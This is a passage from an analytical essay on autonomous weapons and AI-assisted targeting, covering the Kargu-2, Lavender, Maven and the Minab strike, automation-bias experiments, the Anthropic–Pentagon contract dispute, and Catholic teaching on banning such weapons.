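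The claim about the Kargu-2 appears in a single paragraph of the report attached to the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The UN panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

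The panel's use of "or" means that ordinary remotely piloted drones may have carried out all the attacks, and "remotely engaged" suggests an operator. The panel described how the weapons had been programmed, but not an attack in which one of them chose its own target. It also did not specify whether the drones were looking for vehicles or people. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) describes a "possible use" and notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) says the panel implied that they probably had. STM denied that the drone can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

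The Kargu-2 was an autonomous weapon under the Geneva draft if it operated as the panel described, but a remotely controlled drone if a soldier flew it by hand. The panel's paragraph is fairly good evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya, but weak evidence that one of them selected and killed a person.

### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack alone

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals heavily, and a pilot often loses contact with a drone just before it reaches its target. Manufacturers have therefore given some small attack drones software that keeps steering towards the target. The software engages only a target that the pilot has already detected, identified and selected.

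Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the Geneva draft, and the Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous. Different software permissions could make it an autonomous weapon under the draft. It isn't a decision-support system, because it carries out the attack itself.

The drone strikes at most a minute or so after the pilot decides to attack, so circumstances are much less likely to have changed than with a Harpy. But if the link has been lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a soldier raises his hands, and the tracking software might follow the wrong vehicle when two pass close together.

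Public evidence about how well these drones work is patchy and comes largely from the companies and armies that use them. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, published a survey of Russian and Ukrainian efforts titled "The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet". Some developers worry about their own field. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer treats an American missile strike on a school as an example of a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

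Ukraine also has decision-support systems, including Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which gather data from battlefield sensors and offer recommendations (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

### Lavender in Gaza

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation into a program the Israeli army had used to list suspected fighters in Gaza. The investigation reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of people with little human oversight. According to Fortune (2024), the program scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. At one point as many as 37,000 people were on the list. The data behind the scores included some civil defence workers, so the program may have counted rescuers' habits as signs of militancy.

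Abraham's sources were unnamed intelligence officers. Longreads (2024) quotes one who normally spent about "20 seconds" on each name before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. Officers did not have to find out why the program had chosen someone or examine the underlying intelligence, although they knew that the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. That figure must refer to names on the list, because misjudging a tenth of Gaza's roughly two million people would have produced a far longer list. On a list of 37,000, it implies that about 3,700 people should not have been there, and checking that targets were male would remove only the women among them.

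The army denied that the program made the decisions, saying that the data were only advisory and that people still made the key choices about targets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It did not deny that Lavender existed, according to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers approved targets within seconds were probably wrong. Relying on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. This explanation shifts the blame to the commanders, because a commander who accepts a one-in-ten chance of error for thousands of names has made a single decision about all of them before any officer opens a file.

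Lavender is a decision-support system on either account. It seems well established that the program exists and that the army has used AI to guide targeting. The reported length of the checks and the reported error rate depend on testimony from anonymous officers, though several of them gave similar accounts.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone and radar data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) states that, with Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.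 The military confirmed that it was using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort through data in seconds, in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

Maven, like Lavender, is a decision-support system. In these accounts, software proposed targets to people, and no weapon selected its own targets.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths. The Pentagon has investigated but not published its findings, and by September the United States had not officially accepted responsibility. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed officials involved in it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's account: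 the intelligence and satellite images were out of date, the military had cut the staff who protect civilians, and it relied too much on AI for work that had once taken analysts hours. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti gives the same causes in its summary, *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026).

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. David Petraeus, a retired American general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was defending the process, but if he is right, human approval clearly failed to catch a serious mistake.

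The error at Minab seems to have begun with outdated information, which has led armies to bomb the wrong building many times, even without AI. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He fears that AI which only copies existing tasks will repeat such mistakes faster. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could help, since software can compare old records with new photographs more often than an analyst can. Someone would still have to act on the software's warnings, and officials told reporters that warnings had gone unheeded before the Minab strike.

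### Operators who trusted the machine, and a crew that did not

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to the automated systems that track objects and tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They also cite human failures and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

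The operators could not see the aircraft, only symbols on a screen. They had very little time, and they feared that a real missile might kill them if they hesitated. An operator in that position with no separate source of information can do little more than repeat the computer's conclusion.

People can also distrust a machine without good reason, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Algorithm aversion complicates the case for human approval, because a person with a veto can override a machine that is right.

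### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents like these are too rare and too different from one another to show how often people defer to a machine. Horowitz and Kahn therefore ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The final version appeared in a journal in 2024. Each participant had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy:

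1. After learning which features to look for, they practised five times without a time limit and saw whether each answer was right.
2. In each of ten test rounds they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
3. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser either as thoroughly tested and trained or as still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right.
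4. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the least background in AI switched 20 per cent of the time when the advice came from an AI, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who had got every practice round wrong followed the AI more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got every round right.

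These results suggest that a short introduction to AI may make officers trust it more than they should. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the experiment is better evidence of whom people trust than of how a trained officer would treat a target list.

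In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets' true rate could plausibly be between about 4 and 12 per cent.

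The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because the trials seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, and keeping an answer that the AI has confirmed does not show distrust. The numbers of trials, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians, are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

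The comparison between the groups is more useful, though it has weaknesses. The cadets volunteered in return for a little course credit, and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. They also scored 77 per cent during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The adjustment should correct for some of this, but it is not enough to conclude that West Point's training caused the difference.

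Even so, the cadets accepted about one wrong suggestion in twelve when the right answer was visible on the screen. An officer who approves a name from a target list has no such picture to compare it with. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As target-listing software improves, its supervisors may therefore become less likely to notice the remaining mistakes. Training alone cannot solve this if, as Kahn and colleagues warn, an army's own procedures call for more trust in a program than its accuracy justifies.

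### The arithmetic of supervision

An officer who spends *m* minutes on each proposed target can check 60/*m* targets an hour. If a share *e* of the proposals is wrong and the officer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, the number of wrong approvals an hour is

60/*m* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

The table uses the error rate reported for Lavender, 10 per cent, and assumes that the officer catches half of the errors.

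| Time per target | Targets an hour | Wrong proposals an hour | Wrong approvals an hour | Officer-hours for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 18 | 9 | about 6 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 6 | 3 | about 17 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 1.2 | 0.6 | about 83 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | about 167 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 500 |

An officer with thirty minutes should catch more errors than one with twenty seconds, so the table understates the value of time. The difference can be large. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, an officer who never objects approves all 100. One who accepts wrong advice as often as the civilians in the experiment approves 18, and one who does as well as the cadets approves 8. The last two figures are probably too low for a real target list, where errors are harder to see.

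At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve Lavender's 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, the job would take about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 26 officers. Ten minutes may still be too short for a decision to kill someone, but an army of Israel's size has enough officers to do it. If the checks really lasted seconds, commanders chose that pace, since the software did not require it.

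Strikes on the first day in Iran averaged one target every 86 seconds. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 officer-hours, which would require 21 officers working around the clock, or 63 people in eight-hour shifts. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each one. A target that was checked carefully years earlier carries a different risk, that it has changed since the review, as Minab seems to show.

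Software that lowers an army's error rate can still increase the number of mistakes if it also lets the army attack more targets. An army that attacks 100 targets a day with an error rate of 10 per cent hits 10 wrong targets. If new software cuts the rate to 2 per cent but lets the army attack 1,000 targets a day, it hits 20.

### The military case for autonomy

Armed forces want autonomy for several reasons, and the evidence supports some of them better than others.

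Jamming can disable a weapon that depends on a radio link. The UN panel reported that electronic jamming had neutralised Haftar's drones in Libya, while the Kargu-2 was supposed to work without a link. This is a strong reason to let a weapon finish an attack by itself. It is a weaker reason to let the weapon choose the target, since in the Ukrainian method a pilot chooses the target and the drone can still finish the attack if it loses the link near the end. Full autonomy helps more when jamming cuts off the drone before the pilot has found a target.

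A ship under missile attack may have no alternative to an automatic gun, but the advantage of speed is less obvious in planning strikes on land. Kahn and colleagues report that Maven gave commanders in the Iran war information in minutes that used to take hours or days. That matters for a mobile missile launcher, which may soon drive away, but much less for a building. By July Central Command's list of targets in Iran was reportedly almost exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war cannot settle how much speed helps, but this one shows that a military can hit targets faster without winning.

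One person cannot individually supervise every drone in a large swarm. If each decision took 30 seconds, decisions for 100 drones would take 50 minutes. A commander could instead approve one attack by the whole swarm and rely on limits set in advance. The reports from Libya, Gaza and Iran don't describe an autonomous swarm whose results anyone could examine.

Remote control already keeps many soldiers out of danger, but drone pilots in Ukraine often work within range of enemy weapons, and autonomy could let fewer of them do the job. It also reduces the staff needed at headquarters. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit of 20 people that, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. Some of the people no longer needed only moved data around, but others might have noticed that a military building had become a school.

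Supporters also expect better targeting to spare civilians, as Arkin did in 2009, but so far the evidence for this is poor. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased after the software was introduced, though the software did not necessarily cause the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. Lewis attributes the lack of progress more simply to armed forces rarely asking developers for features that prevent civilian harm.

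### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument over whether AI is ready to run weapons became a legal dispute in 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sold them to the US military but prohibited their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the new terms. It refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began. On 3 March he declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

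According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), Anthropic is willing to help America fight, but not to let Claude kill without human involvement. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in February that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons in the future. His objection could therefore disappear as the models improve, unlike those of Asaro and the Holy See.

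The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it could carry out. Eastman (2026), a commentator sympathetic to Hegseth, says in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the central point is the military's freedom to avoid depending on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" would include them.

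An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself. But a manufacturer that doubts its product is safe for a particular use can reasonably refuse to sell it for that use, and the Pentagon could buy from another company. The court cases were mostly about whether the government could go further and exclude the manufacturer.

The Pentagon had acted under more than one law, so two courts heard the case. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude but barred it from labelling Anthropic a security risk or telling contractors to avoid unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

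On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result and upheld the parallel order, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges found, by two to one, "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

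## Pope Francis at the G7 summit, June 2024, and the teaching that followed

On 14 June 2024, ten weeks after the first reports about Lavender, Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada). His speech was about artificial intelligence in general, with one short paragraph calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. His reasons for the ban are spread through the rest of the speech.

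### The invitation

Italy held the G7 presidency in 2024. In the Italian Government's *G7* (2024), dated 26 April, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni announced that Francis had accepted an invitation to the "outreach" session, which is open to guests as well as members. She wanted the other leaders to hear about the Rome Call, the pledge on AI ethics that the Vatican had promoted since 2020. Her announcement did not mention weapons.

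Francis flew to Borgo Egnazia, a resort in Puglia, and opened the session that afternoon. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024), he met separately with several leaders, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2.

Francis read only part of his five-page text because speakers had a time limit, but all of it became part of the official record, according to Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024). The Vatican published both the prepared text and the shorter speech. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quoted the paragraph on weapons in its report of the session.

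### Tools, choices and decisions

The full English text of Pope Francis's speech is in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). Francis begins by describing AI as a tool that people made with their God-given creativity and can use well or badly. He says our ancestors sharpened flints into knives and used them both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other.

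Unlike a knife, which is entirely under its user's control, AI can adapt to a task and, if its designers allow it, make choices that do not depend on the person who set the goal. Francis calls these technical choices, in which the machine picks one of several possibilities using either well-defined criteria or statistical inferences. The Harpy uses well-defined criteria when it compares a radar signal with a stored library, while Lavender used statistical inferences to score people by their resemblance to known militants.

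Human beings choose too, but Francis says they can also decide in their hearts. He calls a decision "a more strategic element of a choice" that demands a practical evaluation. He links it to wisdom, the *phronesis* of Greek philosophy, which is the virtue of prudence his diplomats had relied on in Geneva in 2015.

His argument continues in four steps:

1. Decisions must always remain with people, even when they are dramatic and urgent.
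2. If people had to depend on the choices of machines, they would lose the ability to decide about themselves and their own lives, and humanity would have no hope.
3. People must therefore protect a space for human control over what machines choose, and human dignity depends on this.
4. In armed conflict, states should reconsider autonomous weapons and ultimately ban their use.

An autonomous weapon replaces a decision by an enemy officer. It does not deprive a soldier under attack of a decision about his own life, because he has never had any say in whether the enemy fires. Francis has not yet explained why replacing the officer's decision should matter to the soldier's dignity.

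Later in the address, Francis discusses software that some courts use to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Judges consult it when deciding whether to let him serve his sentence at home. The program may draw on his ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and an unpaid parking fine from years ago may count against him. Francis objects that these categories can contain prejudices and that judges may in practice leave the decision to the machine. He adds that people are always developing and can surprise others by what they do, which a machine cannot take into account.

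This applies closely to Lavender, whose data included civil defence workers. If a rescuer's habits resemble a militant's, someone needs to ask whether there is another explanation for them. Francis overstates the point about surprise, since engineers could train a weapon to recognise a soldier raising his hands. But he gives a reason that concerns the victim: a person is more than the categories a program sorts him into, and someone should consider him as a person before killing him.

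Francis also says that generative AI only rearranges what it finds and does not develop new ideas. That description is out of date, but his case against the weapons does not depend on it. He argues that a person should decide whether to kill, and a machine would not be a person even if it could develop new ideas.

### The Italian text

The English version is a translation of Francis's Italian text, *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo* (2024), and differs from it in three places that affect the argument about weapons.

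- **Control.** Francis asks for *controllo significativo*, or meaningful control. The official English has "proper human control", which hides the fact that he used the phrase Article 36 had introduced in 2013. ANSA translated it as "meaningful".
- **The ban.** The English asks states to reconsider the weapons "and ultimately ban their use". In Italian they should rethink them *per bandirne l'uso*, in order to ban their use. The Italian has no equivalent of "ultimately", which makes the ban sound more distant.
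- **The choice.** In English, no machine should ever "choose to take the life of a human being". In Italian, no machine should choose *whether* to take it, so a machine that considered a man and spared him would also have done what Francis forbids.

In both language versions, Francis asks states to reconsider developing and using these weapons, but the ban he calls for covers only their use. Read literally, it would let a state build and stockpile them, much as China's 2018 position did. He probably did not intend this gap, since he also questioned development, but diplomats drafting a treaty would have to close it.

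### What a machine may not choose

Francis said that no machine should choose to kill. This is stricter than his general rule for AI, under which a machine may choose as long as people control its choices. On his account, machines already choose but cannot decide, so a ban on machines deciding to kill would forbid something he thinks impossible. Leo XIV later avoided this problem by writing that nobody may "entrust" lethal decisions to artificial systems, as quoted by the American bishops' conference, the USCCB.

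The Phalanx can satisfy the stricter rule when it fires at missiles, because missiles carry no people. If helicopters or small boats approach while it is in automatic mode, it may be selecting among targets with people in them, which the rule would forbid.

The Harpy is a harder case because it cannot detect people. On a narrow reading of the sentence, the munition chooses an antenna, and the death of the crew is a side effect. On a wider reading, it chooses whether people live whenever it picks one of two radars, because its choice determines which crew is likely to die. The Italian wording gives some support to the wider reading.

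The narrow reading leads to a ban on weapons that target people, which was part of what the interfaith campaigners had demanded in 2023. The wider reading would extend the ban to weapons aimed at radars, tanks and crewed aircraft. Francis did not define "lethal autonomous weapons", so the text does not settle which reading is right. The narrow one seems more natural, because someone who chooses to take a life ordinarily has that life in mind.

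Francis's call for a ban does not cover target-listing software on either reading, since an officer makes the final choice. The prison example is a closer fit, because an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has in practice left the decision to the program. Francis's demand for human control over the choices of AI programs therefore applies to such software.

### Control as the first step towards a ban

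Francis wanted states to begin with "ever greater and proper human control". This can seem inconsistent with a ban, because states would not need to prohibit the weapons if enough control made them acceptable, and control would be an odd place to start if no amount did.

Francis's demands for more human control and for a ban fit together if he meant control over each choice to kill. As states required more of it, armies would leave fewer of those choices to machines. Once people made all of them, autonomous weapons would no longer be in use, and a treaty banning their use would turn existing practice into law. A government could also start by itself, without waiting for consensus in the Geneva talks, for instance by ordering its forces to keep a human operator able to stop every attack.

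But some forms of control do not lead towards a ban. A planner who halves a Harpy's patrol area has more control over the mission, yet the munition still selects its own target, however small the area. Only greater control at the moment of attack brings a person closer to making that choice, and Francis did not say which kind of control he meant. The Pentagon, whose directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment", could have said that it had taken the first step and saw no reason to go on to a ban.

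### Whether the commander has already decided

A defender of autonomous weapons can accept Francis's distinction between choice and decision and argue that a human being still decides, as he required. Before sending a Harpy into a valley, a commander considers what the attack is meant to achieve, which civilians may be there and how long the munition should search. She then orders the launch and answers for the result. Her judgement is strategic and involves a practical evaluation, so it is a decision in Francis's sense, and the munition makes only the technical choice that follows.

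This defeats the simplest version of his argument, that nobody decides when an autonomous weapon kills.

Francis's appeal to *phronesis* gives him a reply, because practical wisdom concerns particular cases. The commander has decided that radars of a certain type in that valley should be destroyed. But she has not considered whether to destroy this particular radar now that a family has stopped beside it, and the munition cannot consider that.

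The reply is weaker the more she leaves undecided. If she sends one munition for ten minutes against a radar she has just seen on live video, little is left to decide. If she releases a hundred drones for a day against "armed men", she has decided almost nothing about the individuals who will die. People also change in ways that radars do not, so Francis's remark about the human capacity for surprise carries more weight here than it did as an objection to the machine.

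Artillery is as much of a problem for Francis's position as it was for Asaro's argument from dignity. Francis's sentence does not rule out artillery, because a shell does not choose, yet the victims might reasonably prefer a weapon designed to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Francis could answer that the officer who orders a barrage has judged a particular place at a particular time. That is a fair answer, but it would equally justify an autonomous weapon confined to a small area for a few minutes.

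The distinction therefore supports banning machines that choose among people and tightly limiting how widely and how long any weapon may search. It gives much weaker support to banning every weapon that selects a target by itself.

### The G7 leaders' response

In the summit communiqué, the G7 leaders thanked Francis for his presence and contribution. In one paragraph on military AI, they recognised the need for "a framework for responsible development and use", welcomed the states that had endorsed two documents and encouraged others to do so. They wrote that military use of AI should be responsible, comply with international law and enhance international security, but they did not propose banning any weapon.

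The two documents were the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and the REAIM Call to Action. REAIM is a series of conferences on responsible military AI. The United States launched the declaration at the first one, which the Netherlands hosted in February 2023 (Global Solutions Initiative, 2024). The leaders were recommending a policy more than a year old. Officials normally negotiate a communiqué in the weeks before a summit, so Francis probably spoke too late to influence this one.

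Shortly after the military paragraph, the leaders wrote that AI "must not interfere with the decision-making power of judges". This is very close to what Francis wanted for prisoners. But they made no such promise about human decisions over attacks in war, where a mistake cannot be appealed. One explanation is that a ship under missile attack, unlike a court, has no time to wait for a human decision. That would justify an exception for defensive guns, but not the lack of any rule for planned strikes on people.

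Francis's address gave the subject a larger audience than his diplomats could reach in Geneva, but the leaders who heard him made no commitment to act on what he said. No G7 government appears to have changed its position on a ban because of it.

### Hiroshima, July 2024

Less than four weeks later, leaders from eleven religions met in Hiroshima to sign the Rome Call. The organisers were the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interreligious relations. The sixteen new signatories included Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians, Bahá'ís, Jews, Christians and Muslims. Representatives of Microsoft, IBM and Cisco watched them sign in the Peace Memorial Park.

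Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, who headed the Pontifical Academy, read a message from Pope Francis. *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines* (2024) consists mostly of two quotations from the pope's G7 address: the passage on choice and decision, and the call for a ban. Francis wrote that it was crucial for the gathering to remind the world of this call.

The Rome Call, reprinted in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), does not mention weapons. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The most relevant is responsibility, which requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. A commander could satisfy that principle by accepting responsibility for a Harpy before launching it. A rabbi or software company that signed the Rome Call therefore did not, by signing,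 endorse the pope's call for a ban.

On the second day, the organisers presented a separate document, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal*, which does deal with these weapons. Its signatories write that autonomous air and sea drones are "said" to be attacking targets in various places without human judgement, and therefore without adequate moral criteria. They also fear that states will leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. They ask the countries concerned and the United Nations to take the necessary steps as quickly as possible.

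The appeal demands the total abolition of nuclear weapons but does not explicitly demand a ban on autonomous ones, so on that point it is weaker than the message Paglia had read out. It ends with a much broader request, that the world avoid using AI "to harm or destroy life". Taken literally, this would rule out every weapon Francis had in mind, as well as target-listing software and the drones in Ukraine that finish an attack on their own.

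The appeal bases its religious case on the Golden Rule, that people should not do to others what they do not want done to themselves. Earlier interfaith texts had mostly agreed on a conclusion, and this one names a teaching that many of the religions share. But the rule is a better argument against war than against autonomous weapons, because hardly anyone wants to be killed by a soldier either. The signatories do not try to show that people object more to dying by a machine's choice than by a person's, which they would need to do to single out autonomous weapons.

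The organisers also argued, in the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), that the Rome Call represents most people on the planet because 85 per cent of the world's population identifies with a religion. Sixteen signatures cannot show that, and believers often disagree with their leaders about war. Even if the claim were true, it would not help a lawyer who wanted to use the Martens clause against autonomous weapons, because the Rome Call does not discuss such weapons.

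### "Antiqua et Nova"

On 28 January 2025 the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture issued "Antiqua et Nova" ("old and new"), a note on artificial and human intelligence that Francis had approved two weeks earlier. The Holy See Press Office (2025) published it in English. Six of its 117 paragraphs deal with war.

The departments define lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify and strike targets "without direct human intervention". They repeat Francis's call to reconsider the development of these weapons and to prohibit their use, along with his sentence about machines and human life. The definition covers targets of any kind, so it would include a Phalanx shooting down a missile. Francis's sentence would not forbid this, because it concerns only human life. The departments do not say whether the prohibition should follow the definition or the sentence.

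The departments' reason is that the weapons lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment". A rifle also lacks this capacity, but the person holding it makes the judgement. The argument therefore holds only if no person makes the judgement when an autonomous weapon selects a target. Those who say the commander makes it dispute this.

The departments' general discussion of responsibility, earlier in the note, gives those defenders some support. The departments write that only human beings are moral agents and that people who use AI for a task are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". They also call for accountability at each stage of a decision. On this view the commander remains responsible for whatever the Harpy does, and Sparrow's responsibility gap does not arise, at least not morally. The Vatican's objection therefore has to be that the commander had no right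 to delegate this power, not that nobody answers for the deaths.

In a passage on software that scores people on their behaviour, the departments quote Francis's warning against identifying a unique person "with a set of data", and his insistence that algorithms must not exclude mercy or the hope that people can change. They had social and economic decisions in mind, but Lavender also reduced people to scores, with higher stakes. The passage gives clearer grounds for condemning that program than anything in the paragraphs on war, which concentrate on weapons that strike by themselves.

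The departments' most useful addition is the note's argument that autonomous weapons work against the principle of war as a last resort by making war easier to wage. Heyns had made a similar prediction in 2013 without relying on Church teaching. The argument does not depend on the difference between choice and decision, and it would hold even if a careful commander approved every launch. It would also apply to remotely controlled drones, which the Vatican has not sought to ban, so by itself it is a reason for restraint in acquiring any weapon that spares one side the losses of fighting.

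The note is less convincing on catastrophe. It describes the step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of mass destruction as small, and mentions researchers who fear for humanity's survival. Cheap weapons that need no pilots could kill a great many people if an army released enough of them, but that danger comes from their numbers and the choice of targets. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles does not increase that danger. The departments consider the misuse of AI by malicious people a more immediate concern.

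For military AI in general, the note calls for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny", which is much less than a ban. Armies could still use AI for supply, medical evacuation and perhaps proposing targets, provided that someone examines the systems strictly enough. The note does not assign that task to anyone, but under existing law it would mostly fall to the states that build the systems.

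## How states divided, 2018 to early 2026

Pope Francis asked states to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons but did not make clear which weapons he meant. Three years earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed bans with a clearer scope. Governments have since argued over how much of that proposal to accept and whether they need a treaty.

### The Red Cross proposal of 2021

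In May 2021 the Red Cross recommended new, legally binding rules in three parts:

- **Unpredictable weapons.** States would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- **Weapons against people.** States would ban autonomous weapons that target human beings.
- **All other autonomous weapons.** States would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and use near civilians. People would have to supervise the weapons and be able to step in or switch them off in time.

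The first ban follows from existing law, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate. It would mainly affect weapons that keep learning after activation. The second also has a legal basis, since a sensor may not detect that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. But it also rests on the ethical view that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people, an objection that would remain even if sensors improved.

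The second ban would outlaw a Kargu-2 that hunted retreating soldiers by itself. A Phalanx firing at missiles would stay legal, within limits. The Harpy is a harder case because it attacks air-defence radars, which are military by nature and so the kind of target the Red Cross would still allow, but nobody can reliably intervene after launch. An army that wanted to keep such munitions would probably have to add a datalink, or send them only into small, empty areas for short periods.

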